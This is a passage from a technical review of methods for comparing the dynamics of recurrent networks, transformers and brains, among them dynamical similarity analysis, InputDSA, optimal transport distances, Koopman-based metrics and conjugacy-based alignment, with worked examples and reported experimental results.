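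Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues compared DSA with Procrustes and CKA in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*. Their networks received two noisy inputs and, after a delay, indicated which had been weaker on average. This task combines elements of two simpler ones, indicating the weaker input without a delay and indicating the stronger input after a delay. Earlier work had found that recurrent networks solve the combined task by reusing dynamics from the simpler tasks.

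The researchers trained some networks on all the parts of a task and others on only some of them. They then froze everything except the input weights and trained the networks on the full task. Networks that had learned all the parts should most resemble networks trained freely on the full task and least resemble untrained networks. DSA produced this order. The median distance from networks that had learned all the parts was 0.27 to freely trained networks, 0.34 to networks that had learned some parts and 0.60 to untrained networks. CKA and Procrustes found no significant differences, even between trained and untrained networks.

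Across 3,456 comparisons at different stages of training, pairs with a larger DSA distance also tended to differ more in accuracy, while CKA and Procrustes showed a very weak trend in the opposite direction. But the DSA relation explained only about 12% of the variance, and accuracy is weak evidence of which method a network uses.

The choice of settings affects how much these results mean. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays spaced six steps apart, so a stacked vector spans nearly the whole 200-step period they analysed. They chose these values because DSA did best with them on simulated chaotic systems, then reported that DSA slightly outperformed the other measures on those same systems. The trained networks are a fairer test because the settings stayed the same. They report that other settings changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

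Guilhot and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose hidden state follows a linear update that depends on the input. Under DSA, untrained Mamba networks were about as close to the freely trained networks as fully pretrained ones were. The researchers suggest that Mamba may solve such simple tasks with the dynamics it has from the start, and learn mainly in the layers that read them out. CKA and Procrustes, however, separated the untrained networks from the pretrained ones. Training may have changed the geometry of the hidden states without changing their dynamics, or it may have changed the dynamics in a way that DSA did not detect at these settings.

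### How much identically trained networks differ

The largest of these studies, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much networks vary when only their random starting weights differ. Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 plain recurrent networks on four tasks, usually 50 per condition. They define a condition's dynamical degeneracy as the average DSA distance between its networks. They also compared the networks' recurrent weights, after reordering units to make the weights match as closely as possible, and measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those used in training.

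| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for dense or high-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning here means that training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The researchers made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay over which a network had to remember something, or asking for a second output. They argue that the first row arises because a harder task leaves fewer workable dynamics. Added channels could also bring the fitted matrices closer together even without this effect, because more of each network's activity would then follow inputs and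 outputs that all the networks share. Variation under SVCCA did not follow the same pattern, so the result is specific to the dynamical measure.

To find out how large a DSA distance must be to be meaningful, Huang and colleagues split each network's recordings in two and computed the distance between the halves. For flip-flop networks, the 95% confidence intervals for this baseline lay between 0.006 and 0.016. Across tasks, the baseline intervals were on average about ten times smaller than the distances between networks. Networks trained in the same way therefore differ by more than sampling error, and "close to zero" on a map of flip-flop networks does not necessarily mean equivalent. A distance above the baseline does not establish a different computation either, since the two counters are 1 apart with no sampling error.

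The second row of the table is most relevant to whether DSA can identify a shared algorithm. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task, but their errors on longer trials varied more, which Huang and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting to the training task. DSA compared the networks only on trajectories from the training trials, and greater similarity there did not make the networks generalise in the same way.

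## Inputs, noise and attention in dynamical comparisons

DSA fits one matrix to everything that moves a network's state, and in a sequence model much of that movement comes from the inputs. Suppose the ring counter receives a tick only at every second step and holds its state in between. If we stack two successive states and keep rank 2, DSA fits a turn of 45 degrees per step instead of 90. The distance between this run and a run of the same network with a tick at every step is 1.08, whereas the rings that count modulo 4 and modulo 5, which compute different functions, were only 0.44 apart.

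### Separating inputs from recurrence

The problem is easiest to fix when inputs add to the state. For a single unit with the update $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$, regressing each state on the previous one gives the correct coefficient of 0.5 if successive inputs are unrelated. If each input is instead 0.8 times the previous input plus fresh noise, the same regression gives 0.93, because the current state is then correlated with the next input. Adding $u_t$ as a second predictor restores the coefficient to 0.5.

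Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, do the same for whole networks by fitting

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,$$

where $A$ describes the recurrent dynamics and $B$ the effect of the input. A pulse of input first changes the state by $B$, then by $AB$ a step later, then by $A^2B$, and so on. InputDSA compares these responses:

$$\min_{C^\top C = I}\ \sum_{k=0}^{T} \|C A_1^k B_1 - A_2^k B_2\|^2.$$

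Because the responses are changes of state rather than update rules, $C$ multiplies them on one side only. The ordinary Procrustes formula then gives the best $C$, with no need for DSA's gradient search. One can also use this $C$ to score the two parts separately, as $\|CA_1C^\top - A_2\|^2$ and $\|CB_1 - B_2\|^2$, or fit $C$ to the recurrent part alone, as DSA does. The joint score ignores any dynamics that the input does not excite.

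When only some units are recorded, the input also reaches them indirectly through unrecorded units, and plain regression then mixes some of the network's own dynamics into $B$. Huang and colleagues avoid this with subspace identification, a technique from control theory that infers a hidden state from past inputs and recordings before fitting $A$ and $B$.

They tested the method on four simulated 20-unit networks, one for each combination of two recurrent matrices and two input matrices. They ran each network four times with different random inputs and recorded two of its units. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups, shows how well the distances recovered the networks that shared a matrix:

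| How the matrices were fitted | Same recurrent matrix | Same input matrix |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, without inputs | 0.60 | – |
| Regression with inputs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores come from one set of simulations, but subspace identification also did best across 100 sets. The inputs made DSA's groups less distinct, but the groups were still visible.

Researchers often do not know the true inputs, especially in brains. Huang and colleagues distorted the inputs in ten ways, and the resulting distances mostly kept a correlation above 0.75 with those from undistorted inputs, even when the distortion was nearly as large as the signal. In networks trained on a reaching task, the recurrent distances stayed close to the correct ones even when random numbers replaced the inputs. Huang and colleagues present this as robustness. It may also mean that inputs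 hardly affected the recurrent comparison in that task, in which case DSA could have done about as well.

A second application used 15 recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning to steer towards the source of a simulated odour. The five best found it in 20% to 65% of episodes, and the five worst never did. The best networks responded to inputs in similar ways to one another, but their recurrent dynamics did not differ significantly from those of the five worst. In recordings from rats that judged which side had produced more clicks, a measure of how strongly inputs can steer the neural state fell by a median of 48% once an animal had committed to a choice.

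### Inputs that change the update rule

In the counters, a tick determines whether the state rotates, rather than being added to the state. Inputs also change the update rule in many trained sequence models, including gated networks and the linear recurrent networks of Grazzi and colleagues.

Suppose a tick arrives at each step with probability one half. Over a long run, the best additive fit to the ring counter is

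$$A = \tfrac12(I + A_{\text{ring}}), \qquad B = 0.$$

$B$ is zero because a tick moves opposite states in opposite directions, and these effects cancel. A second ring network turns at every pause and stays put at every tick, so it counts pauses. Its best fit is the same. Every InputDSA distance between the two networks is 0, however many delays we use, although they respond in opposite ways to every input. A model that included products of state and input could distinguish them.

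With random ticks and no delays, the one-hot network's eigenvalue of $-1$ becomes $\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$, and its DSA distance from the ring counter falls from 1 to 0. This removes the false negative, but only because the inputs are now unpredictable.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes additive inputs and that these inputs must vary enough to excite all the dynamics. They also note that separating input from recurrence can become impossible when the input is a function of the state. The odour-tracking networks come close to this case because their movements determine their next odour input, as does a language model that takes the text it has just generated as input.

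### What noise reveals

Noise acts like an input that nobody chose, and it can expose dynamics that averages hide. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, explain why with a linear system

$$x(t) = Ax(t-1) + b(t) + \Sigma w(t),$$

in which $b(t)$ is the input and $w(t)$ is random noise with variance 1 in every direction. Over many runs, the mean $m(t)$ and the covariance $P(t)$ of the state follow

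$$m(t) = Am(t-1) + b(t), \qquad P(t) = AP(t-1)A^\top + \Sigma\Sigma^\top.$$

A suitable input can produce any average trajectory, whatever $A$ is, as in the three decision networks from the original DSA tests. The second equation does not contain the input, so the spread of single runs around their average depends only on $A$, the noise and the initial spread.

Stochastic shape distance, which Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, extends Procrustes distance to this spread. With equal weight on means and covariances, it is

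$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \sum_t \|m_x(t) - Qm_y(t)\|^2 + \mathcal B^2\!\left(P_x(t),\, QP_y(t)Q^\top\right).$$

$\mathcal B$ is the Bures distance, which aligns the square roots of two covariance matrices by a rotation and measures what remains.

Two systems can still have different dynamics when their spreads match at every step. Suppose one unit keeps 0.9 of its deviation from the mean at each step and receives noise of variance 0.19, while another keeps none of its deviation and receives noise of variance 1. If both start with variance 1, both stay there, since $0.81 + 0.19 = 1$. If their means are also equal, their stochastic shape distance is 0. But the covariance between successive states is 0.9 for the first unit and 0 for the second. In general, the covariance between $x(t)$ and $x(t-1)$ is $AP(t-1)$, which determines $A$ whenever $P(t-1)$ is invertible.

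Nejatbakhsh and colleagues therefore compare the covariances between all pairs of time points. They collect these in one large matrix for each network and factor it as $LL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular. Their causal optimal transport distance replaces the Bures terms with

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_T}\ \|L_x - L_y\,\mathrm{diag}(R_1,\dots,R_T)\|^2,$$

with $L_y$ computed after the rotation by $Q$. Each $R_t$ is a rotation or reflection of the noise at a single time step. The entries of $L$ describe how a random shock at one time changes the state later. In the linear system these responses are $\Sigma$, $A\Sigma$, $A^2\Sigma$ and so on, apart from a rotation of the noise. InputDSA uses the same list, with a known input in place of noise. For the two units above, followed for two steps, the distance is 1.06.

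"Causal" means that noise from different times must not be mixed. One network might determine its answer at the first step and hold it in a very faint signal until the second, while another determines its answer only at the second step. Their trajectories can look almost identical, and ordinary optimal transport would give a distance near 0. The causal version distinguishes them because the information becomes available at different times.

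To test the distance, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues adjusted both the input and the noise in the three types of decision system so that the averages and covariances matched at each time point. Procrustes and stochastic shape distance no longer separated the types, but causal optimal transport did. DSA also separated them when its delays and rank were well chosen, but could fail with other settings. It is insensitive to differences in the amount of noise.

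Causal optimal transport is still partly a geometric measure. It aligns networks using only rotations and reflections and compares their states at matching times, so it gives a nonzero distance between two conjugate networks whose codes are curved differently. Many trained networks are also deterministic once their inputs are fixed, so a researcher has to supply the noise.

### Unreliable modes, rank and cost

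Fitting a matrix always produces eigenvalues, but Coote and Colbrook (2026) warn in *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation* that many of them may have nothing to do with the true Koopman operator. One can check each candidate. A genuine eigenfunction $g$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $g(x_{t+1}) = \lambda g(x_t)$, so the relative error

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sum_t |g(x_{t+1}) - \lambda g(x_t)|^2}{\sum_t |g(x_t)|^2}$$

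should be close to zero. For the ring counter with a tick at every step, $g(a,b) = a + ib$ and $\lambda = i$ give an error of exactly 0. With random ticks, the fitted eigenvalue is $\tfrac12(1+i)$ and $\rho^2$ is $\tfrac12$, a clear sign that no fixed linear rule is at work.

*KoopSTD* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses such residuals to discard unreliable components before comparing systems. It first separates timescales with a short-time Fourier transform, which breaks the recording into short windows and each window into frequencies, so that fast and slow changes no longer have to share the same few coordinates. A singular value decomposition and a least-squares fit then give the Koopman matrix. Zhang and colleagues tested residual filtering and timescale separation individually in an ablation on the chaotic Lorenz system, and they report that the method groups physical and neural systems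 better than existing measures do. However, discarding components cannot recover missing ones, such as the ring counter's eigenvalue of $-1$.

The choice of rank, which changed the distance between the counters from 0 to 1, is one of two problems that Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) address in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*. They count the singular values of each network's stacked data that exceed

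$$\tau = \omega(\beta)\,s_{\text{median}},$$

where $s_{\text{median}}$ is the median singular value and $\omega(\beta)$ is a known factor that depends on the matrix's proportions. They then use the larger of the two counts for both networks. For lightly noisy recordings of the counters this should give rank 3, which keeps the distance at about 1. An automatic rule takes the choice away from the researcher, but it does not remove this false negative.

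DSA is also slow because it enforces an exact rotation after every search step. Fast DSA uses quicker methods that stay close to a rotation. On the deformed and cut ring attractors, it reproduced DSA's pattern about 15 times faster.

Comparing only the eigenvalues takes less computation, but different systems can share them. Behrad and colleagues built two nonlinear systems with equal eigenvalues and different eigenvectors. Fast DSA separated them, while an eigenvalue-based method struggled to. Whether this extra sensitivity is an advantage depends on the purpose of the comparison. If two matrices have the same eigenvalues, all distinct, an invertible linear change of coordinates turns one into the other, so for linear systems the extra sensitivity separates pairs that differ only by such a change.

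Germain, Flamary and colleagues (2025), in *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein Metric for Operator Representations of Dynamical Systems*, combine both kinds of information. They turn each system into a set of points, each consisting of an eigenvalue $\lambda$ and the subspace $\mathcal V$ that belongs to it. Moving one point onto another costs

$$\eta\,|\lambda - \lambda'| + (1-\eta)\,d_{\mathcal G}(\mathcal V, \mathcal V'),$$

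where $d_{\mathcal G}$ measures the distance between subspaces and $\eta$ sets the balance. The distance between two systems is the lowest total cost of moving one set onto the other. Eigenvalues are in units of real time instead of time steps, so the distance between recordings of the same oscillating system stayed low and almost constant when the sampling rate changed. A comparison of eigenvalues alone did not pass this test. In classifying time series from 14 datasets, the metric matched or clearly beat direct comparisons of the fitted matrices.

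This metric assumes that both systems share a state space, but two networks with unmatched units do not. In *A Data-Driven Koopman-Behavioral Distance for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Sutavani and Vaidya (2026) pass the states through a set of functions and compare the subspaces spanned by short stretches of trajectory, without fitting a matrix. Their distance has a related limitation. It is unchanged by a nonlinear relabelling $h$ if the functions are adjusted to match $h$, but $h$ is unknown for two trained networks.

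### Applying dynamical measures to transformers

All these methods assume that the current state, or a short stretch of states, determines what comes next, as it does in a recurrent network. An attention layer instead computes its output at token $T$ as a weighted sum over the whole history,

$$o_T = \sum_{t\le T} a_{T,t}\,W u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and the weights $a_{T,t}$ depend on the inputs themselves. During generation, a transformer usually keeps the results it needs from earlier tokens in a cache. The complete state is this cache, which gains an entry with every token, and the vector at the newest token is only a small part of what determines the next one.

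*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a framework that writes attention, state-space and recurrent models as one linear, time-varying recurrence. The recurrence's matrices can change at every step, so a single fitted matrix can at best summarise them.

Researchers also have to choose which trajectory through the network to compare. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes horizontal trajectories, which follow the newest token at a fixed layer, from vertical ones, which follow one token through the layers. Vertical trajectories have no fixed update rule, because every layer has its own weights. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) still fits Koopman modes to them, to compare the directions along which one model transforms prompts about different topics. This comparison can show whether a model processes two topics alike, but matching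 two models layer by layer would be harder, especially if they differ in depth.

DSA on a transformer usually takes the horizontal route and stacks several successive states of one layer. This measures how predictable the layer's activity is from its own recent past, but may not show how the network produces that activity. For example, the transformer that recounts all past ticks matched the ring counter under CCA. Its DSA distance from the ring counter is also 0 if its last layer holds the ring states and a tick arrives at every step. Yet no ring state in the transformer produces the next one, because computation at later tokens does not use the last layer's earlier states.

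Attention can also build a delay embedding. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) trained one-layer transformers and linear recurrent networks to predict one noisy variable of the three-variable Lorenz system. They then tried to decode the other two variables, which the models had never seen. The recurrent networks contained more information about these variables from the start, but the transformers gradually narrowed the gap during training. Across models, nonlinear decoding accuracy correlated with prediction quality at 0.76.

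If both architectures reconstruct the Lorenz system, matrices fitted to their hidden states may agree because both describe the system that generated the data, even though one model updates a memory and the other looks back at past inputs. Giving InputDSA the tokens as inputs may reduce this confound, but attention multiplies inputs by one another, which InputDSA's additive model cannot express.

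The cache can also hold information that has not yet affected the recorded layer. Suppose two transformers read a long story, and only one of them stores the colour of a door mentioned in the first sentence. Their last-layer states could agree until someone asks about the door. A stack of twenty delays covers only twenty tokens, and a longer stack would still contain nothing about the colour if the colour had never affected that layer. A full recording of a recurrent network's hidden state would include any such stored information.

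KoopSTD found that the last-layer dynamics of larger GPT-2 models were more consistent across inputs than those of smaller ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues later modeled a language model's state in *ReLaX* as $x_t = F(x_{t-1}, \omega_t)$, where $\omega_t$ is the randomness in choosing the next token, and noted that each state depends on all earlier steps. Both statements can hold if $x_t$ includes the key-value cache, but not in general if $x_t$ is only the last-layer vector. The GPT-2 result therefore describes regularities in one layer's output, which models could share while using their caches differently. Testing whether a state carries the computation forward requires changing it and observing the tokens that follow.

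## Whether matching linear models implies the same dynamics

Even if the recordings are complete and the fitted matrices predict every step perfectly, it is unclear what a small DSA distance implies. Ostrow and colleagues suggested that DSA could measure how far two systems are from topological equivalence, but left the proof to future work. Godara and colleagues argue that it does not do so in general, because conjugate systems can be far apart under DSA and systems that are not conjugate can have equivalent Koopman operators.

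### What a relabelling does to a linear model

Let $f$ and $g$ be the update rules of two systems without inputs, and let $h$ be a relabelling with $h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$. Choose some functions of the first system's state and stack their values in a vector $\Phi(x)$, and do the same for the second system with $\Psi(y)$. If the functions are rich enough, two matrices $F$ and $G$ advance them by one step:

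$$\Phi(f(x)) = F\,\Phi(x), \qquad \Psi(g(y)) = G\,\Psi(y).$$

The relabelling turns every function of $y$ into a function of $x$. If the functions in $\Phi$ can express the results, there is a matrix $P$ with $\Psi(h(x)) = P\,\Phi(x)$. The functions in $\Psi$ then take the following values, first if we update a state and relabel it, and second if we relabel the state and update it:

$$\Psi(h(f(x))) = P\,\Phi(f(x)) = PF\,\Phi(x), \qquad \Psi(g(h(x))) = G\,\Psi(h(x)) = GP\,\Phi(x).$$

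Both orders lead to the same state, so the two results agree for every $x$, and $PF = GP$.

For the ring counter, take the functions $1$, $a$, $b$ and $a^2-b^2$, and for the one-hot counter take its four units. On the four states of the ring, the relabelling that proved the counters conjugate becomes

$$P = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1&2&0&1\\ 1&0&2&-1\\ 1&-2&0&1\\ 1&0&-2&-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row means that the first one-hot unit equals $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 a + \tfrac14(a^2-b^2)$. With these functions, $PF = GP$ holds exactly, and the DSA distance between $F$ and $G$ is 0 instead of 1.

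The entries of $P$ are constrained because each row describes what one function becomes when the states are renamed. Renaming preserves products, so the value of $uv$ at $h(x)$ is the product of the values of $u$ and $v$ there. It also keeps constant functions constant. Most rotations do neither. Godara and colleagues give the example of an orthogonal matrix that swaps the constant function with the function $x$, which no renaming of states could produce. DSA would allow this matrix as an alignment but exclude a $P$ that does come from a renaming and is not orthogonal.

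### Equivalent operators without a relabelling

Bernoulli shifts provide the counterexample in which DSA's criterion is too loose. In these systems, a state is a row of random symbols that extends endlessly in both directions, and every update moves the row by one place. One system has two equally likely symbols and the other has three.

With two symbols, written as $+1$ and $-1$, the useful functions are products of the symbols at finitely many positions. Each update shifts the positions by one, so $s_0s_3$ becomes $s_1s_4$ and then $s_2s_5$. Apart from the constant function, every product belongs to an endless chain like this, and there are countably many chains. With three symbols, each position needs two functions instead of one, but there are still a constant function and countably many endless chains. Pairing each two-symbol chain with a three-symbol chain gives a unitary operator,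 the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation, that turns one Koopman operator exactly into the other.

The systems are still not conjugate. A row that returns to itself after $n$ updates repeats a block of $n$ symbols, so one system has $2^n$ such rows and the other has $3^n$. A conjugacy would have to match these rows one to one, which is impossible even at $n=1$, where one system has two and the other has three.

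This is more a problem in principle than one likely to arise with trained networks. *On the history of the isomorphism problem of dynamical systems* (2011) recounts a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1932. If a system does not split into separate parts and its Koopman eigenfunctions span all functions, then any system with an equivalent operator is a relabelling of it. The relabelling preserves probabilities but need not be continuous. The counters meet both conditions on their four states, but Bernoulli shifts fail the second because their only eigenfunctions are constant.

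### Conjugate systems with different matrices

The opposite error already occurs with two-by-two matrices. Let

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9&0\\ 0&0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9&1\\ 0&0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-2.5\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out gives $HA_1 = A_2H$, so $y = Hx$ is a conjugacy. But no rotation relates the matrices, because rotations preserve the sum of squared entries, which is 1.06 for $A_1$ and 2.06 for $A_2$. To find the distance, expand

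$$\|A_1 - QA_2Q^\top\|^2 = 1.06 + 2.06 - 2\operatorname{tr}(A_1QA_2Q^\top).$$

Since $A_1$ is symmetric, only the symmetric part of $A_2$ affects the trace. The eigenvalues of that symmetric part are 1.2385 and 0.1615, and the best $Q$ pairs the larger one with 0.9 and the smaller with 0.5. The trace is then 1.195, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.729} = 0.854$.

The distance reflects a real difference. Under $A_1$ every state shrinks at every step, whereas under $A_2$ the state $(0,1)$ grows to a length of about 1.5 before it decays. This transient growth matters to someone who studies noise, but conjugacy does not depend on it. Because the search over rotations also compares such transients, the documentation for DSA's software, PyPI's *Generalized DSA*, recommends comparing only the eigenvalues if conjugacy is the sole concern.

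DSA's whitening can remove this failure, as it did for the stretched ring network. To see why, suppose $y_t = Hx_t$ at every time point and the first recording has covariance $C$. The second then has covariance $HCH^\top$, and the matrix that takes the whitened $x_t$ to the whitened $y_t$ is

$$Q = (HCH^\top)^{-1/2}HC^{1/2}, \qquad QQ^\top = (HCH^\top)^{-1/2}\,HCH^\top\,(HCH^\top)^{-1/2} = I.$$

Only a rotation or reflection separates the whitened recordings, so the distance is 0.

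This depends on the trajectories matching. Suppose each run lasts one step and we whiten by the starting states without subtracting a mean. If the first system starts from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the second from their images $(1,0)$ and $(-2.5,1)$, the distance is 0. If both start from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whitening changes nothing and the distance stays at 0.854. When a linear $h$ relates two deterministic recurrent networks, including their starting states, their trajectories match automatically on the same inputs, but trajectories in noisy recordings from two brains may not.

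It also depends on the fits keeping every direction. Let a system with matrix $A_1$ start from $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let a relabelling stretch the second coordinate tenfold. At rank 1, one fit keeps the direction that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and the other keeps the one multiplied by 0.5. The distance is 0.4, although the trajectories differ only by the relabelling.

Whitening does not help with nonlinear relabellings, even when nothing is truncated. Suppose $x$ halves at every step and $y = x^3$, so $y$ shrinks to an eighth of its value at every step. The map $h(x) = x^3$ is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so the two systems are conjugate, but their fitted matrices are the numbers 0.5 and 0.125. Adding delays does not help, because earlier values are multiples of the current one. The fitted models match only if we add $x^3$ to the functions used to fit the first system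 and $\sqrt[3]{y}$ to those used to fit the second.

Godara and colleagues show that $P$ is orthogonal, in orthonormal bases, exactly when $h$ preserves the measure that weights the functions. With matched trajectories and whitening, this condition holds for the recorded states. The choice of functions is then a bigger problem than the restriction to rotations, because the delay functions for one network need not correspond to those for the other. *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2024) instead compares systems in the coordinates of their Koopman eigenfunctions and derives equivalent conditions for conjugacy there. In those coordinates, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5.

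### One update matrix, two outputs

Two sequence models can have conjugate update rules and still produce different outputs. Suppose two networks both update their state with $A_1$ and start at $(1,1)$. One outputs its first coordinate, which gives 1, 0.9, 0.81, and the other outputs its second, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.25. Their DSA distance is 0, and the identity map is a conjugacy between their update rules. No relabelling of the states can make the outputs agree, because one output is always multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the other by 0.5.

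The definition of conjugacy for sequence models requires $r(x) = s(h(x))$, which excludes this pair. Godara and colleagues consider systems without readouts or inputs. With inputs, each input $u$ has its own pair of matrices $F_u$ and $G_u$, and a single $P$ must satisfy $PF_u = G_uP$ for every $u$.

### Searching over relabellings

Conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), the alternative that Godara and colleagues propose, searches over relabellings instead of rotations. A researcher specifies a family of candidates $h_\theta$. For each one, least squares finds the matrix $P_\theta$ for which $\Psi(h_\theta(x)) \approx P_\theta\Phi(x)$ holds best on a set of sample states. The score is the smallest relative error in the relation derived above:

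$$d_{\text{CSA}} = \inf_\theta \frac{\|P_\theta F - GP_\theta\|}{\|P_\theta\|}.$$

$P_\theta$ need not be square, so the two systems can have different numbers of functions. In the cubing example, if one system has the functions $x$ and $x^3$ and the other has only $y$, the true $h$ gives $P = (0\;\;1)$ and an error of 0.

Godara and colleagues tested CSA on logistic maps, $f_k(x) = kx(1-x)$, which go from settling at a fixed point to chaos as $k$ rises from 2 to 4. They took ten values of $k$, used 25 functions to fit a matrix for each, and computed the distances between all pairs. They then changed the representation of one member of each pair and recomputed the distances. A measure of conjugacy should return the same distances both times.

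One test relabelled the states by $h_\theta(x) = x + \theta\sin(\pi x)$. As $\theta$ rose to 0.3, the correlation between the new and the reference distances fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA, which also recovered the correct $\theta$. Another test kept the states unchanged but described one system with sines and cosines and the other with Legendre polynomials. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

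A third test used delays, as DSA normally does, on a simple contraction and relabelled copies of it. The CSA distance was at most about 0.08, while the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, reached 0.5 to 0.8. This version of DSA fits the projected delay vectors without whitening them, so the standard software may give different results. Whitening is unlikely to have removed the problem, however, because delays of the contraction supply only two independent functions and the relabelled copies needed a higher rank.

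In every test, Godara and colleagues gave CSA a family of relabellings that included the true one. They also gave it the functions themselves, and in the delay test the exact update rules, whereas DSA used only the fitted matrices. The tests therefore show that the criterion works when the true relabelling is among the candidates, but not that anyone could find it for two trained networks. Godara and colleagues say they did not aim to provide an automated procedure.

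A family of candidate relabellings can also be too narrow for the relation it is supposed to test. Four of the ten logistic maps have $k$ strictly between 2 and 3, and these four are conjugate to one another through continuous relabellings. *Neural Vector Field Transformations* (He, 2026) explains that, for systems in continuous time, a smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse preserves the eigenvalues at a fixed point, but a merely continuous one need not. The same is true of maps. The eigenvalue at the nonzero fixed point of $f_k$ is $2-k$, which differs among the four, so none of the smooth candidates $h_\theta$ can relate them.

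If the family of candidate relabellings is too broad, the score can be misleadingly small. Suppose one system multiplies its state by 0.5 and another by 0.9, the functions are the constant and the state itself, and the candidates are $h_\varepsilon(x) = \varepsilon x$. Then $P$ is diagonal with entries 1 and $\varepsilon$, and the score is $0.4\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the score is 0.004, because the candidate moves every state close to the fixed point, where any two contractions look alike. The relabellings in the published tests map the unit interval onto itself, so they cannot shrink every state in this way.

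### Learning the relabelling

For networks with many units, nobody can write down a short list of candidate relabellings. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) describes DFORM, a method that trains a neural network to act as the relabelling. DFORM compares systems in continuous time, $\dot x = f(x)$ and $\dot y = g(y)$, where $f$ and $g$ give the velocity at each state. The relabelling $\varphi$ is an invertible linear map followed by a smooth flow, so it always has an inverse.

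A state that moves with velocity $f(x)$ moves with velocity $D\varphi(x)f(x)$ after relabelling, where $D\varphi$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $\varphi$. Training makes this velocity point in the same direction as $g(\varphi(x))$. The average cosine between the two directions gives one score and the inverse map gives another. Chen and colleagues call the smaller score the orbital similarity. The method does not approximate the dynamics as linear, but it needs velocities at sampled states and, in its basic form, two systems of equal dimension.

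By default, orbital similarity ignores speed. A state that circles once a second and one that circles twice a second have a score of 1, although networks built on them would produce outputs at different times. A variant that also compares speeds is closer to conjugacy.

A nonlinear relabelling often improved the match only slightly over a linear one. Two Van der Pol oscillators, whose states settle into differently shaped loops, scored 0.904 with a linear map and 0.971 with a nonlinear one. For eight-dimensional systems that were nonlinear relabellings of each other, linear maps scored above 0.9. Systems that are not equivalent can also score highly. A system with a continuous line of stable states was quite similar both to systems with one stable state and to systems with two. Chen and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since systems on either side of a change in the number of stable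 states can behave almost identically, but it also means no fixed threshold can separate equivalent systems from the rest.

They also criticise methods that align only linear models. If $H$ aligns two matrices, so does $HJ$ for every invertible $J$ that commutes with the first matrix. For $A_1$, $J$ can be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. All these maps fit the linear models equally well, but most send a fixed point of one nonlinear network to a state that is not a fixed point of the other. In their tests on recurrent networks, some training runs matched the linear behaviour at the origin almost perfectly but put the other fixed points in the wrong places. Taking the best of five runs usually solved this. Restricting the search to rotations, which makes DSA miss some conjugacies, also removes most of the ambiguity.

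Every method leaves some ambiguity in the relabelling, because moving each state along its own trajectory for a fixed time before relabelling it gives another relabelling that fits equally well. This doesn't affect whether a relabelling exists, but if someone uses one to transfer hidden states from one network to the other, the transferred state could be several steps early or late.

### What a found relabelling proves

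For the counters, checking $h$ on four states was a proof. A trained network usually visits too many states to check, and the learned $h$ has some error. Suppose the error $\|h(f(x)) - g(h(x))\|$ is at most $\varepsilon$ on every state the first network visits, and $g$ increases the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$. If $y_0 = h(x_0)$ and $e_t$ is the distance between $h(x_t)$ and $y_t$, then

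$$e_{t+1} \le \varepsilon + L\,e_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 0.01. With $L = 1$, as for a rotation, the error can grow by 0.001 per step. The ring counter's decoder tolerates errors of up to 0.707, so when $L = 1$ the relabelling guarantees the correct output for 707 ticks. With $L = 1.1$, the bound after 100 steps is 138, which is too large to guarantee the correct output.

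An average score such as DFORM's does not supply the $\varepsilon$ in this bound. An average cosine of 0.971 could mean that the directions differ by 14 degrees everywhere, or that they agree perfectly on 98.5% of the sampled states and are opposite on the rest, which may include the states at which a network makes its decision. He describes a similar problem in training, where a learned relabelling hid an eigenvalue mismatch in a region around the fixed point that was too small for the samples to reach. The remedy was to sample at distances evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and to check that the relative error stays the same closer to the fixed point.

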